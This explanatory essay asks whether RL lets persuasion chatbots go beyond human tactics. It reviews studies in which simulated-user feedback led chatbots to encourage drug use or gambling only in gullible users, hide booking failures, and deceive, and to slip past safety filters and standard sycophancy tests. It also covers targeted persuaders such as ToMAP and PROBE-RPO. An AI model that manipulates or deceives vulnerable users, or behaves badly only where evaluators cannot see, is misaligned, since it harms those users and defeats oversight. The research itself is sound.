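*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the starting model matters. The researchers invented biographies, taught a small model some of the facts during training, and supplied others only in the prompt. A combined question required both kinds of fact. For instance, to give the occupation of a magazine editor's business partner, the model might have to read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the partner from training.

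One model learned the two separate skills, recalling facts and reading them from a prompt. Another learned to answer combined questions from written examples. The table shows both models' accuracy on combined questions before any RL.

| Type of combined question | Taught the separate skills | Taught combined questions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sequence of relations | 35% | 90% |
| New sequence of familiar relations | 28% | 76% |
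| Sequence with a relation not practised before | 24% | 18% |

Cheng and colleagues then gave several starting models the same RL on 12,800 combined questions. A model that had learned both separate skills nearly doubled its accuracy at every level. Models that had learned only one did not generalise well. Models taught with a few combined examples gained almost nothing, despite starting from similar accuracy.

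Even with 512 attempts per question, the model with both skills still solved more questions after RL than before it. For the model taught on combined examples, the difference had almost vanished by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL can build a new ability, but only from parts the model has already mastered. The difference at 512 attempts is good evidence that RL did more than make common answers reliable, though the successful combinations could still have been present before RL at probabilities too low for 512 attempts to be likely to reveal them.

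*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a case in which the separate skills were not enough. It uses chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five problems brought large improvements when the written examples included chains of two, but none when they covered only the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

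The length of the training problems may partly explain the tension between these results. Yuan and colleagues started RL with two functions, where a model can succeed by chance fairly often. In *Select and Improve*, the shortest RL problem had three parts, so a model that had never seen a chain may have had almost no successes to learn from. Cheng and colleagues' model with both skills already answered 24–35% of combined questions before RL, so there were many correct answers to reward. But early success cannot be the whole explanation, because their models that had seen a few combined examples began at a similar level and barely improved.

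### Joining modules and inventing a strategy

*OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* both trained models on separate skills, but only the bouncing-ball model combined them well. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of combination. Programs combine "structurally", so code for gravity and code for a moving container can go into the same simulation and each do much the same job as before. Many mathematics problems require skills to be combined "strategically", meaning the solver has to invent a new reasoning step. For example, knowing how to find divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials is not enough to find a common divisor of two polynomials.

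This explanation fits the results, but it was made after the fact. The two studies used different models, amounts of training data and tasks. He and colleagues' sequences of insertions are also purely structural, yet practice on single insertions helped little with them. One difference is that a bouncing-ball program only has to describe the modules, which a computer then runs, whereas a model that updates a list in text has to keep track of every intermediate result itself.

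Another experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* shows that the boundary depends on what counts as a part. Its puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers devised new puzzles and a new text format for the solutions, so the pretraining data could not have contained these solutions. Every solution combines two basic types of component, one that removes tape and one that adds it, and the prompt explains both.

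On one set of 100 puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. It learned nothing from RL that rewarded only complete solutions. The researchers then tried giving partial credit for each check a program passed before switching to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. On a harder set of puzzles, partial credit raised the number of checks passed but never led to a complete solution.

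The successful programs arrange two familiar components in new ways, so they count as recombinations if each component is a part. But the model had to find a plan for arranging them, which looks more like inventing a strategy. The breakfast routine is ambiguous in the same way. It can be described as a personal question followed by a small request and then a larger one. But the clever part is arguably using the donor's breakfast to set the price, and none of the three moves contains that idea.

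### From puzzles to donors

None of these studies tests persuasion, but fundraising resembles the more successful experiments in one respect. A donation comes at the end of a conversation in which the chatbot has usually made several moves, so RL on donations rewards combinations from the start. The charity would train on individual moves alone only if it scored each message separately.

A gift can also act as partial credit, which is usually missing from puzzles with one correct answer. If a three-move tactic would raise 60 pence and two of its moves raise 45, RL can strengthen those two before the model has sampled all three together.

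The chatbot can probably make most of the ordinary moves already, but it may be less able to make those that safety training discourages. In one of Kong and colleagues' experiments, the written solutions left out four functions that the RL problems still included. After RL, accuracy on unseen three-step combinations was 36%, compared with 55% when the written solutions covered every function. If persuasion worked similarly, discouraging guilt trips before RL would make new combinations that use guilt less likely, but still possible.

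The comparison is weakest where moves affect one another. A function that reverses a string does so whatever came before it, but an offer to match a donation may sound generous after a friendly chat and suspicious after a guilt trip. Suppose a plain request raises 30 pence, and adding either a story or a matching offer brings that to 40. Using both might raise 50 pence, or 65 if the story makes the offer more believable, or 25 if the donor starts to feel manipulated. We can't tell which from the results for each move alone. A reward model trained without examples of the two together might add their effects and predict 50. If the true figure were 25, RL would then train the language model to use a combination that raises less than the plain request.

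A program also cannot mark a fundraising conversation right or wrong, and gifts are a noisy substitute. With the standard deviation of 40 pence used earlier, an analyst would need about 250 conversations of each type to detect reliably that a combination raises 10 pence more than the best of its moves used alone. If the combination occurs once in 8,000 conversations, collecting 250 examples would take about two million conversations. RL can learn from weaker evidence than an analyst would accept, but it may then strengthen a combination that raised more only by chance.

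To test this directly, researchers could reward one copy of a chatbot for single moves and another for whole conversations, then compare how much money each raises from real donors using combinations that neither had practised. They would also have to recognise those combinations. Petrova and colleagues' three labelling models agreed on 34% of single turns. If agreement on each turn were independent of the others, the models would agree on all the labels in a three-turn sequence only about 4% of the time.

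## Familiar tactics aimed at particular people

The veteran canvasser thought even the combination of moves in the breakfast routine was old. If so, feedback training changed only which donors get the routine, without giving the chatbot a new move or sequence.

### The same frequency, different people

A cue is anything a model can read about a person, such as a remark about children or a note stored from an earlier conversation. A tactic's probability given a cue c is the share of conversations containing c in which the persuader uses the tactic:

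P(T | c) = P(T and c) / P(c)

If everyone has exactly one of a set of cues, the tactic's overall probability is a weighted average:

P(T) = Σ P(c) × P(T | c)

Retargeting changes the terms of this sum, but the total can stay the same, as it did when the chatbot shifted its small requests towards parents.

In an extreme hypothetical case, a chatbot tells a random 2% of its users that a child will go hungry tonight unless they donate. After training, it says this to exactly the 2% who cannot resist guilt.

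| | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the appeal before training | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of the appeal after training | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| KL divergence | ln(1/0.02) ≈ 3.9 nats | ln(1/0.98) ≈ 0.02 nats | 0.098 nats on average |

The average is 0.02 × 3.9 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.098 nats, which is less than a fifth of the 0.51 nats in the earlier example, where guilt-laden replies rose from 10% to 50%. Smaller target groups lower the average further. If the chatbot had used the appeal on one user in 10,000 and then learned to pick out exactly the right one, the divergence would be 9.2 nats for that user and 0.001 nats on average. Developers who watch only the average could easily mistake such a small value for noise.

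A reviewer could miss the change too. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two vulnerable users on average, and 13% of such samples would include none.

A KL penalty doesn't protect a group of users just because the group is small. Lambert's reweighting formula gives the best probabilities for each conversation separately, so the number of vulnerable users doesn't affect them. Suppose the appeal raises 50 pence more than the alternatives from a vulnerable user and 10 pence less from anyone else. With a penalty rate of 10 pence per nat and a starting probability of 2%, the formula raises the appeal's probability to 75% for vulnerable users and lowers it to 0.7% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%.

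The formula assumes that training finds the best distribution. A group that makes up 2% of people supplies only 2% of the conversations, so a real model might learn a single approach that suits the majority.

### A therapy chatbot and its most gullible users

Williams and colleagues tested whether 2% is enough. They trained their chatbots with a repeated version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by a language model, which rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers updated the chatbot on these conversations before starting the next round.

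They created four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations. At first, every simulated user rewarded the chatbot for behaving badly.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool has failed | To hide the failure or talk the user out of booking |
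| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model rarely did anything harmful, though it gave some harmful advice and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

Not everyone in therapy rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues next divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their habit, and the others did not. Each user came with a short profile, presented as the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The profiles implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

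When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while treating the vast majority properly. In one example from a run with 10% gameable users, a restaurant owner has gone three days without methamphetamine and asks whether a small dose would help him get through the week. The researchers gave the chatbot two versions of his profile that differed only in his character traits. The chatbot told him to take the drug when the profile described him as dependent on its guidance. When the profile described him as willing to examine his addiction, the chatbot praised his three days without the drug and suggested other ways to cope.

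This differs slightly from the 2% example above. The starting model rarely encouraged anyone's habit, so the overall rate rose, but even perfect targeting would raise it only to about 2%.

Williams and colleagues saw similar harmful behaviour emerge when they trained three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Their experiments with conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than their experiments with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make long manipulations more effective.

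### Without the word "gullible"

A profile that calls someone gullible makes it much easier for the chatbot to identify a user it can manipulate. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with other cues, this time making half the users gameable.

In one version, gameable users liked red, other users liked blue, and the profiles didn't mention gullibility. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful, so it tries harmful replies less often.

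In another version, they removed the profiles and made the two groups' opening messages hard to tell apart. The chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but did so easily in two-turn conversations. They also tried giving both groups identical openings, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

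That level of accuracy would not be enough if only 2% of users were gameable. Out of 1,000 users, the chatbot would encourage harmful habits in 15 of the 20 gameable ones and 196 of the 980 others. About 93% of the harmful conversations would be with people who dislike such replies, and their low ratings would push the chatbot to stop. So the result for a 2% minority depends on a clear written cue, and the results without one depend on a much larger group of gameable users.

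By the same arithmetic, an appeal that gains 50 pence from a vulnerable donor and loses 10 pence from anyone else raises more money on average, before any KL penalty, once the chance that the donor is vulnerable exceeds one in six. If that chance starts at 2%, the evidence must multiply the odds by about ten to reach the threshold. A single remark is unlikely to be that informative, but six independent remarks could be if each is 1.5 times as common among vulnerable donors as among others, because 1.5^6 is about 11.

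### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harmful behaviour. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into every round. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions of this filter. It often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere, and it failed in two ways:

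- In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations. The chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.
- In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed many subtle cases. It stopped the booking chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage the user from booking, for example by asking about the weather at the destination. The researchers had shown the filter the error messages and told it that hiding them was deceptive.

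Standard tests were poor at detecting the problem. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged, even when every user had been gameable. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, the scores were the same as the starting model's. This is expected if the chatbot misbehaves only after a particular cue that the test questions don't contain. Adding safety examples improved some scores without making the therapy chatbot less harmful.

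A developer could search for the behaviour by reading the training conversations, which contain the cues. An outside evaluator usually has no access to those conversations and would have to guess the cues.

The chatbot's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. When asked to reason in writing before answering, the trained model almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, although in some cases it also openly planned to deceive or manipulate them. The researchers had repeatedly prompted it to explain its motives, and they caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

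### What was new to the model

Williams and colleagues showed that RL from user ratings can make a chatbot treat users differently based on a cue, even when very few users display it. They did not show that this behaviour was new to human writing, and novels and court records contain plenty of people who encourage a friend's gambling or exploit a trusting person. The base model may already have linked gullibility with such behaviour before safety training suppressed it, in which case RL partly restored a pattern learned in pretraining.

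The favourite-colour experiment is better evidence of a newly learned link. Popular books describe the supposed personalities of people who like red, but there is no obvious reason why human text would show harmful therapy being given only to them. The model must therefore have learned most of that link from the ratings during RL. The link was unusually easy to learn because the researchers had made favourite colour a perfect predictor of how a user would rate the chatbot.

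The simulated users also limit what the experiments can show about real people. Williams and colleagues write that testing real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful, since the chatbot would have to give them harmful advice. They cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that real evaluators can be misled. However, paid evaluators usually tell a model nothing about themselves, so it can learn tricks that work on evaluators in general but not which evaluator is easiest to fool.

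They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This is consistent with their results, but it can't show that the feedback caused this behaviour or that the chatbots had learned to single those users out.

### Systems designed to read the listener

In the therapy experiments, targeting was a side effect of optimizing for good ratings. Other researchers have built persuaders designed to adapt to each listener.

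The fundraising system that Zeng and colleagues trained is close to a pure case of retargeting, because it chooses among 27 existing labels and takes most of its sentences from human conversations. At each turn, it estimates the donor's personality from the latest exchange and uses the estimate to choose the next label. The estimate consists of 81 numbers based on the survey answers in PersuasionForGood. Versions with the estimate generally earned more predicted reward than versions without it. But the donors were simulated, and the models that predicted the rewards were weak. The best one explained about 15% of the variation in donations, and the one that predicted whether donors would agree to donate did no better than chance. The higher predicted rewards are therefore little reason to expect more money from real donors.

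*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026), short for Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader, describes a persuader that estimates the listener's opinions instead of personality. The persuader first lists three objections the listener might hold. A small classifier then reads the conversation and predicts how strongly the listener agrees with each one. The persuader receives these predictions before it writes, and RL rewards it for moving the listener towards the claim. The listeners are language models that report their agreement after every turn.

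Against the listener used in training, the 3-billion-parameter persuader built on Qwen2.5 produced the following average shifts in agreement over three sets of topics.

| Version | Average shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No RL | 8.4 |
| No RL, but shown the objections and predicted agreement | 8.2 |
| RL without listener information | 14.7 |
| RL with the list of objections only | 11.9 |
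| RL with objections and predicted agreement | 19.2 |
| RL with objections and the listener's actual agreement | 19.4 |

The gain came from estimates of what the particular listener thought, which were almost as useful as the real answers. The list of objections alone did not help. The model also needed RL to use the estimates. When Han and colleagues withheld the information about the listener from the fully trained persuader, its average shift fell from 19.2 to 14.5 points, so its success depended on that information.

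The advantage did not hold for every listener. Across two persuaders, three listeners and three sets of topics, ToMAP beat RL without listener information in 13 of 18 comparisons. The Qwen-based version did worse on all three sets when the listener was Llama 3.1, possibly because the researchers had trained the classifier on a different model's opinions.

ToMAP also conceded points, sought common ground and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model did. These are ordinary debating moves, and counting them across all conversations can't show whether the persuader chose them to suit the listener. Because the comparison was with an untrained model, RL alone might also account for the increase.

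Human experts read 100 of the conversations and guessed the listener's final opinion on a five-point scale. Their guesses matched the listener's own report 78% of the time, so the reports were mostly consistent with what the listeners had said. This doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political study, personalisation had only a small effect on real people.

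### Finding out why someone resists

PROBE-RPO starts with less information than ToMAP. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each simulated listener has a hidden reason for resisting, which the persuader can discover only through conversation. In one scenario, a hospital executive must persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped develop. Her strongest argument is that the hospital's accreditation is at risk, but any hint of administrative motives makes him resist harder.

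After every turn, the software puts three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the listener, which it then discards:

- Has the persuader understood my real worry?
- Is the persuader's approach effective?
- Am I more open to the proposal than before?

For each question, it subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", then averages the three results to get a belief score B between −1 and 1. The reward for the turn is half the change in that score, (B_new − B_old)/2. The persuader also receives a final reward based on the listener's decision and another model's rating of the persuader's strategy.

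A good opening question can earn this reward immediately by making the listener feel understood, before the persuader has used the answer. But to measure that feeling, the software has to read the simulated listener's internal state, which it couldn't do with a real donor.

In 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for a version trained without the turn-by-turn rewards and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained models. The results varied with the listener's hidden reason for resisting.

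| Reason for resisting | Approach the scenario calls for | Acceptance before RL | Acceptance after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position is part of the person's identity | A way to change without losing face | 5.6% | 63.9% |
| A firmly held belief | Evidence | 6.7% | 60.0% |
| Dislike of being pressured | A free choice | 4.5% | 40.9% |
| Mixed feelings | Help in sorting them out | 0% | 23.5% |

These results don't show how far the persuader adapted to each reason. Liu and colleagues report acceptance by reason but count conversational moves by turn, and detecting retargeting would require counting moves by reason. Using a generally better routine for every reason could also raise all four acceptance rates. In a separate analysis, explaining who would do what and by when was the move most strongly associated with acceptance, while questions about the listener's concerns were not significantly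 associated with it.

Liu and colleagues also write that the persuader learned to ask questions first and argue later without explicit instruction. But the prompt they gave every persuader includes the advice "Diagnose first", and the final strategy rating rewards asking about concerns before arguing. The persuader didn't discover this tactic through RL, though RL made it much better at following the advice.

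The persuader also did well against listener models it had not trained with, reaching 75% acceptance with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the type of listener that was hardest to persuade varied by model. On the 60 scenarios used for this comparison, listeners with mixed feelings accepted 12.5% of the time when the training model played them and 62.5% of the time when GPT-5.6 Luna did. A persuader trained on simulated people may therefore learn how one model plays a hesitant person, which could differ from how hesitant people behave.

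### Known types, unnoticed cues and personal histories

A persuader can choose its targets by a type people already recognise, a cue nobody has written about, or what it has learned about one individual. Human writing contains a lot of advice on reading people, so the amount a model would have to learn from RL depends on the case.

**Known types.** Salespeople and confidence tricksters have long looked for people who are lonely, trusting or eager to please. Liu and colleagues took their four kinds of resistance, and the approaches that suit them, from published psychology. A model can therefore learn from human text how to recognise such people and what to say to them. If a safety-trained chatbot begins to exploit gullible users, its behaviour is retargeted relative to the starting model, but perhaps not relative to the pretraining distribution. Researchers could test this by giving the base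 model the same profiles and measuring how often it exploits each group. RL might still make the chatbot better at recognising such users from indirect evidence, or at choosing the most effective of several known approaches.

**Unnoticed cues.** Here the link between the cue and the tactic is new. Donors who write in short sentences might respond unusually well to matching offers. Fundraisers who had never noticed this would make the offer equally often to donors who write short and long sentences, and so would a model that imitated them perfectly. A model trained with RL could learn the difference from donations alone. Searching the pretraining data for the chatbot's sentences would turn up nothing unusual, because only the pattern across many conversations is new.

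People can also easily see such patterns where none exist. An analyst who tested 1,000 irrelevant cues at the usual 5% significance level would expect about 50 to look important by chance. Similar coincidences can distort RL training, particularly when a cue is uncommon and donations vary widely. The red and blue profiles avoided this problem because colour predicted the ratings perfectly and each group contained half of the users.

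**Personal histories.** Over a year of conversations, a chatbot might learn that one donor gives more on days when she has spoken to her sister. Pretraining data could not contain that fact unless someone had written about her. But the method is ordinary. Friends and relatives learn each other's weak points in the same way, and novels often describe them doing it. A chatbot might also do this without RL, by reading its notes on earlier conversations. If the starting model would have made the same appeal after reading those notes, training has not retargeted the tactic.

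Training a chatbot with RL on many different people could make it better at learning about individuals, as in the therapy experiment where both groups began with identical messages. Learning from a single donor's gifts would be slow, because at one gift a month, the roughly 30 trials needed to judge a tactic in the earlier example would take two and a half years. The donor's replies give faster feedback, and ToMAP and PROBE-RPO use that kind of evidence to track a listener's opinion from turn to turn.

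Williams and colleagues warn that a user's feedback, combined with a chatbot's memory, could produce harmful behaviour that appears only with that user's profile. An evaluator without the profile might never see this behaviour, however many test conversations they ran.

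## Which kind of absence the imitation-bounds argument needs

Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbots learned to exploit a small group of users, using only tactics found in human text. This result is awkward for the imitation-bounds argument, which depends on what is absent from that text. The argument has the following steps.

1. Pretraining makes a model produce what human text contains.
2. Human text contains only tactics that people have used or described.
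3. Later training does not reach tactics that are missing from the model.
4. Therefore, the model's means of exploiting people go no further than tactics that people have used or described.

These steps are a reconstruction, since writers on the subject tend to state only one of them or assume the conclusion. A PyTorch guide to training methods gives a version of step 1. If a model learns chess by copying Magnus Carlsen's games, it may reach his level, but "he is going to be your ceiling". This describes training on demonstrations, which has the same objective as pretraining. The guide rejects step 3, adding that a model trained with RL can keep trying until it gets really good. Lv and colleagues defend step 3 by arguing that RL only reweights what a model could already produce.

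Jones and Bergen list reasons why language models might have little effect on persuasion. One is a version of the imitation-bounds argument's conclusion, that the models may not improve on the most persuasive messages people can write.

Experiments on tools raise a more general doubt about imitation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* describes asking people to draw a circle without a compass. Most chose a round-bottomed teapot over a ruler. Five language models scored between 59% and 83% on a related imitation task, similar to people, but did worse when the answer required an unusual choice of object. The experiment dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models. It also tested a new use for a familiar object, which resembles retargeting a tactic more than inventing one.

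### A proposal to ban data on human weaknesses

The law professor Martin Skladany proposes a law that depends on similar reasoning in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*. It would ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, including work on loss aversion, herd behaviour, framing effects and anchoring, in which the first number people see influences their later judgments. He argues that developers cannot foresee every way around the restrictions on a model's outputs, but they can inspect its data before training begins.

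The ban would remove explanations of these weaknesses but leave most of the writing that exploits them. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 papers on anchoring and 100,000 fundraising letters that suggest gifts of £100, £50 or £25, in that order. A model trained without the papers would still write such lists about as often as one trained with them. It might not recognise the word "anchoring", so a user might be unable to request the tactic by name, but the tactic would not be absent in any of the four senses.

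Skladany concedes that an AI might work out the same weaknesses from the way people communicate, but argues that this is no reason to abandon the ban. The ban could still have some effect on tactics that appear in print mainly as descriptions. However, one way he proposes to enforce it is for governments to try to make models reveal any behavioural economics they contain. A model that cannot explain anchoring could pass that test and still use anchoring in every letter it writes.

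The ban also relies heavily on step 3. The research describes weaknesses that seem to affect people's decisions, so tactics based on them may well earn high rewards. If RL sampled such a tactic at all, it could make the tactic common again.

### Three different conclusions

"Means of exploiting people" in step 4 could refer to any of three things, and each gives a different conclusion:

- **No new tactics.** The model never uses a tactic that people have neither used nor described.
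- **No more persuasive power.** The model never persuades people more effectively than human persuaders do.
- **No new targets.** The model never singles people out for a tactic on cues that human persuaders would not have used.

A chatbot can use a new tactic, choose a new target for an old one, or outperform human fundraisers, and it can do one of these without another. A chatbot that sends only sentences written by human fundraisers might raise more than any of them by choosing the right sentence each time. A chatbot that sends blank messages uses a new tactic and probably raises nothing. A chatbot that uses an old guilt trip only on donors who write in short sentences has a new target but no new tactic, and it may still raise less than a good canvasser.

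### No new tactics

This conclusion would follow if the starting model assigned a probability of exactly zero to every tactic missing from human text. RL cannot reward a reply that the model never samples, and Lambert's reweighting formula keeps a probability of zero at zero.

But step 2 is about human text and step 3 is about the model, so step 1 has to guarantee that a tactic with zero probability in the text also has zero probability in the model. It cannot, because softmax gives every finite text some probability. Cohen and colleagues' theorem even describes an ideal imitator that, in unprecedented situations, gives noticeable probability to things people would never do.

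A defender of the argument could replace "zero" with "too rare to sample". The bound then applies only to a stated number of samples, and it covers particular tactics better than new tactics in general. Suppose that human text lacks a million tactics and that the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of using each one in a given reply. A training run that samples 128,000 replies has about a 0.01% chance of including any particular tactic. But the tactics together make up one reply in a thousand, so the run should include about 128 replies that use one of them.

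Most of those would presumably be useless. If one in 10,000 raised more money than the usual replies, the run would have about a 1% chance of sampling a useful one. If one in 100 did, the chance would be about 72%. Nobody has measured this share for persuasion, so we can't infer that RL will miss every useful new tactic just because each one is rare.

Because tactics can be recombined, the defender must decide whether only single moves count as tactics or combinations do too. If only single moves count, steps 1 and 2 are fairly plausible, but the conclusion allows any combination of old moves, including the whole breakfast routine. If combinations count too, the conclusion is much stronger, but step 1 is false, because even before feedback training a model can produce combinations that no person has written.

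### No more persuasive power than people have

For plain imitation, a bound on performance is a theorem. Zhang and colleagues imagine several experts who respond to the same inputs, and a model that imitates them perfectly. Each expert has an equal chance of having written any given response, so the model's responses follow the average of the experts' distributions. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs:

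R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the highest of R₁, …, Rₖ

If three fundraisers raise 20, 30 and 40 pence per conversation, a model that imitates them raises the average, 30 pence. Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model does better than its best source. They show that this is impossible here unless something changes the distribution the model has learned.

Lowering the sampling temperature is enough to make an imitator answer better than the fundraisers it learned from. Suppose each fundraiser gives the best answer to a donor's objection 40% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among six weaker answers. Sampled ordinarily, the imitator also gives the best answer 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always chooses the most probable answer, which is the best one. The effect is like a majority vote, so it works only if the fundraisers make different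 mistakes. If they shared a bad habit, the imitator would reproduce it.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict moves in human chess games. At near-zero temperature, models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest this is because the games in its data were less varied. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions.

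The theorem also assumes that every expert is equally likely to respond to each input, but real writers specialise. The table gives a hypothetical example with two fundraisers and equal numbers of parent and student donors.

| Writer | Average gift from parents | Average gift from students | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser A | 50 pence | 20 pence | 35 pence |
| Fundraiser B | 20 pence | 50 pence | 35 pence |
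| Imitator, if both write equally to everyone | 35 pence | 35 pence | 35 pence |
| Imitator, if A writes only to parents and B only to students | 50 pence | 50 pence | 50 pence |

In the last row, the imitator outperforms both fundraisers without lowering the temperature or using a new sentence. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, an imitator can surpass both this way only if each tends to write more in the contexts where they do better. With r for each expert's reward and g for the probability that they wrote the text in a given context, the condition is that

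(r_A − r_B) × (g_A − g_B)

must be positive on average. In the last row it is 30 × 1 for parents and (−30) × (−1) for students. If both write equally to everyone, it is zero.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. Even when each expert was right about only 1% of the facts, a model trained on the writing of enough experts became almost perfectly accurate, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Fundraising may not meet that condition, since the people who send the most appeals may not be the best fundraisers.

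A harder test used questions that required two facts known to different experts. No single expert could answer them, but the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a method that guessed from simple associations. The model got over 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes beating the best individual from the stricter standard of beating whoever is best at each question. In the table, the imitator that raises 50 pence beats both A and B overall, but only equals A with parents and B with students. Even that might worry a charity, because every donor would face an imitator as persuasive as the fundraiser best suited to persuade her.

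The bound on persuasive power doesn't follow from any of the four senses of absence. Even if every new tactic had zero probability, a model could choose among old ones better than any person does. The argument also needs the premise that some person already uses the available tactics as well as they can be used. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with professional canvassers suggests that this premise is false for at least one fundraising task.

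Transcendence does little to weaken the bound on new tactics. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework does not cover "skill discovery".

### No new targets

Suppose human fundraisers mention a deadline to 10% of donors, regardless of what the donors have written. If RL starts from a model that imitates these fundraisers well, it will often sample messages that mention a deadline with every kind of donor, and can learn from the donations which donors to use them with more often.

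A model can start using a tactic on new targets even if nothing is absent from human text, so no kind of absence could prevent this. To rule out new targets, step 3 would need the premise that later training cannot change who receives a tactic. Williams and colleagues' experiments contradict that premise, at least for simulated users.

### Predictors and imitators

An influential objection to step 1, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to multiply, but a model has to factor each product to predict what comes next. Training a model to predict text can therefore reward abilities that its writers did not have.

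The same is true of fundraising transcripts, which usually include the donor's replies. To predict whether a donor will say yes or no, a model has to estimate how people like her react to what the fundraiser has just written. Pretraining thus rewards a model for learning what influences donors, even if no fundraiser or donor has understood it.

However, a model does not necessarily acquire every ability its objective rewards. A perfect predictor would also write like the people it predicts. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their mistakes. With ordinary sampling, such a chatbot would write like human fundraisers, including their clumsy appeals, and would use its knowledge of donors only when writing the donor's lines. Step 1 therefore still holds as a claim about ordinary samples from a very accurate model.

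The knowledge could still matter during RL. A chatbot that can already predict donors' reactions does not have to learn all their weaknesses from donations. It might only need to learn to use those predictions when it speaks as the fundraiser. Researchers could test whether models that predict donors better also improve faster when RL trains them to raise money.

A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post accused him of defending a modest claim, that the training task is prediction, while asserting a bolder one about what the trained model is. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also separates the task from the system, and argues that people are predictors in a comparable sense. The reviewer added that by 2024 the limits of a model trained only to predict human text no longer mattered in practice, since developers were also using human feedback and synthetic data.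 That criticism applies equally to the argument and the objection. If the training data includes model-written text, step 2 leaves out some of what the model learned from.

### Patterns that nobody has described

Step 2 seems almost true by definition, but a model could stay within its limit and still do great harm. The tactics that people have "used or described" include those of confidence tricksters, cult leaders and fictional villains.

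Text can also contain evidence for a tactic that nobody has used or described. Cunningham suggests that a model trained on astronomical records might detect a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. The model would answer as an astronomer would if asked directly where Venus will be, but it might use the cycle to fill in the position if given the opening words of an observation report.

A charity's archive could work the same way if it recorded each letter with the gift that followed. A model might repeat the advice in fundraising manuals when asked which appeal works best, but use a pattern that isn't in the manuals when asked to fill in the gift after a particular letter. Someone could then compare the predicted gifts for thousands of possible letters and find a letter that no fundraiser would have thought to send. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in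 this way, so for now this is only a possibility.

### What people recognise but cannot write

The best-developed objection to step 3 is that people judge many things better than they produce them. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives this as a reason for training on human feedback. For example, people can easily say which of two backflips looks better, but would struggle to write an exact formula for a good one.

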